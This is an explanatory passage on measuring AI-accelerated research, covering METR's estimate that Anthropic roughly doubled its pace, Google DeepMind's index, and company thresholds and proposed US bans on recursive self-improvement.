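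Mean time between failures, a common measure in engineering, can grow without limit in a finite time even when the machine improves at a steady rate. If a machine completes 95% of its steps correctly and improves by one percentage point a year, the average number of steps between failures rises from 20 to 100 in four years, then grows without limit as the fifth year ends.

| Year | Steps correct | Average steps between failures |
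|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 20 |
| 1 | 96% | 25 |
| 2 | 97% | 33 |
| 3 | 98% | 50 |
| 4 | 99% | 100 |
| 5 | 100% | Infinite |

The last column has a singularity in year 5, while the middle column moves in equal steps to 100%. Ord calls this a coordinate singularity, a term from physics for one that comes from the way we measure and vanishes on another scale. He thinks METR's time horizon works somewhat like this. If the horizon went to infinity, an AI would be perfectly reliable at the kinds of task in the benchmark, but it might still learn slowly or lack originality.

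Taking logarithms does not change whether growth is singular, because a quantity and its logarithm reach infinity at the same time. But it can change whether growth accelerates in percentage terms. If a system's monthly growth rises from 10% to 20% to 30% and so on, the percentage growth of its logarithm still falls every month.

Each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index corresponds to roughly 15% more effective compute, so a rise of 10 points a year is about a fourfold yearly gain, and 20 points a year is about sixteenfold. In a headline about AI progress, "twice as fast" on the index therefore means that the yearly multiplier for effective compute is squared.

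### What the 2026 evidence shows

#### Anthropic

METR concluded in November that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The public report focuses on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, which had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

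The answer depends on which models one counts. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* points out that the public models alone could show a single jump with Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged trend, which would match the first row of the table of invented gains. Including unreleased models makes the pattern look more like the second row, and raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the figure was 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Anthropic's earlier pace may have looked slower than it was, which would exaggerate the change.

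METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, though it thought other causes had mattered a lot in late 2025. If the pace has doubled, one simple reading is that it would have risen by about 20% without AI. The AI help came mostly from models assisting researchers, and rarely from models doing research alone.

This is evidence of acceleration, mostly from AI, but not yet of self-sustaining acceleration. A research staff that works twice as fast thanks to AI, and stays at that speed, fits the second row of the table. To fit the third row, each gain must speed up research enough that the next one comes sooner. The evidence is therefore consistent with the estimate by Cunningham and colleagues that the loop was still below the threshold, with a 9% boost per index point when 15% was needed. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it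 had changed its mind about bottlenecks several times and was not confident.

The public report also doesn't show which parts of the system the faster research changed. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress. Outsiders can't tell whether better optimisers, better data or many small changes produced the gains, so the finding neither supports nor refutes the view that optimisers or chips are decisive.

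A speed-up that never becomes self-sustaining could still matter a great deal. Ord gives the example of research running ten times as fast with no change in the shape of the curve, which would fit a decade of progress into each year.

#### Google DeepMind

In October, Google DeepMind reported that its AI research had not significantly accelerated overall. Its index of Gemini's progress, built from 92 tests, had risen by 0.118 points a month since April 2026, compared with 0.091 before, but the difference was not statistically significant. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more investment and computing power. The assessment also drew on a survey of 12 senior staff.

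So the report doesn't establish an acceleration or a step, but it doesn't rule out either. 0.118 is 30% more than 0.091, and a few months of data can't reliably detect a change of that size. A 30% speed-up would be at the bottom of METR's range for Anthropic, so the two companies may differ less than the headlines suggest.

In late November, Kavukcuoglu credited recursive self-improvement with part of the recent gains in Gemini 4. The interview gave no figure for the effect, according to unwire.hk's *AI 自我改進帶動 Gemini 能力躍升 Google DeepMind 主管稱仍須保留人類監督* (2026). It also covered models that came after Argon, so it doesn't strictly contradict the October report. Without a measurement, the interview can't distinguish between the three rows, though his remark that there had been no sudden change counts against a single large step.

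#### What companies could publish

Cunningham and colleagues list figures that companies could share without revealing much. The most useful would be the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency inside the company, the split of research spending among people, data, experiments and running AI agents, and the share of technical advances that AI produces. Outsiders could use these figures to estimate the strength of each link in the loop instead of inferring it from benchmark scores.

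The same paper distinguishes narrow capabilities, such as optimising code against a benchmark, from the broad ones that matter in the wider economy. Narrow capabilities could accelerate without the broad ones. METR's finding concerns well-specified tasks, where success is easy to check, so it may overstate how fast models are improving at other tasks.

### Where companies and lawmakers draw the line

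Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI-accelerated progress that applies whether the company observes the acceleration or expects it. In an amended securities filing on 10 November 2026, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, and it based that decision on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

Others thought the observed evidence might already have been enough. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought they had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR took the November findings to show that Anthropic had passed its line for "dramatic acceleration". *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research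 group says* quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as agreeing that AI was speeding up the company's research, but saying it was hard to know exactly how much.

This threshold is based on the speed of progress, regardless of which part of the system changes. That suits a process in which many small gains can add up, and it can apply long before AI does all the research. In a review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) had criticised the company's argument for overlooking substantial acceleration before that stage. But applying the threshold requires a baseline and a measure of speed. Estimates for the same company range from 1.1 to 2.9, so whether it crosses almost any numerical line in that range could depend on which estimate is used. Counting expected acceleration avoids waiting for a trend to become clear, but it means relying on the company's forecast.

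American lawmakers have mostly defined the AI they want to ban by its traits and abilities. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits, regardless of how or how quickly they developed. In the same month, Representative Ro Khanna announced a bill against self-improving AI, and Casar has since called for a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI.

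A ban of that kind applies to the process, which is closer to the question of whether one gain helps to produce the next. What it covers depends largely on how the law defines "builds". If the definition includes any AI that contributes to a better one, the ban would cover the coding assistants that AI companies use every day. If it includes only AI that works without people, the ban would miss most of the acceleration that METR found at Anthropic, where researchers were still in charge. A law that listed particular parts, such as the optimiser or the chip design, would not have covered the shift to reasoning models in 2024, when the pace of progress nearly doubled.
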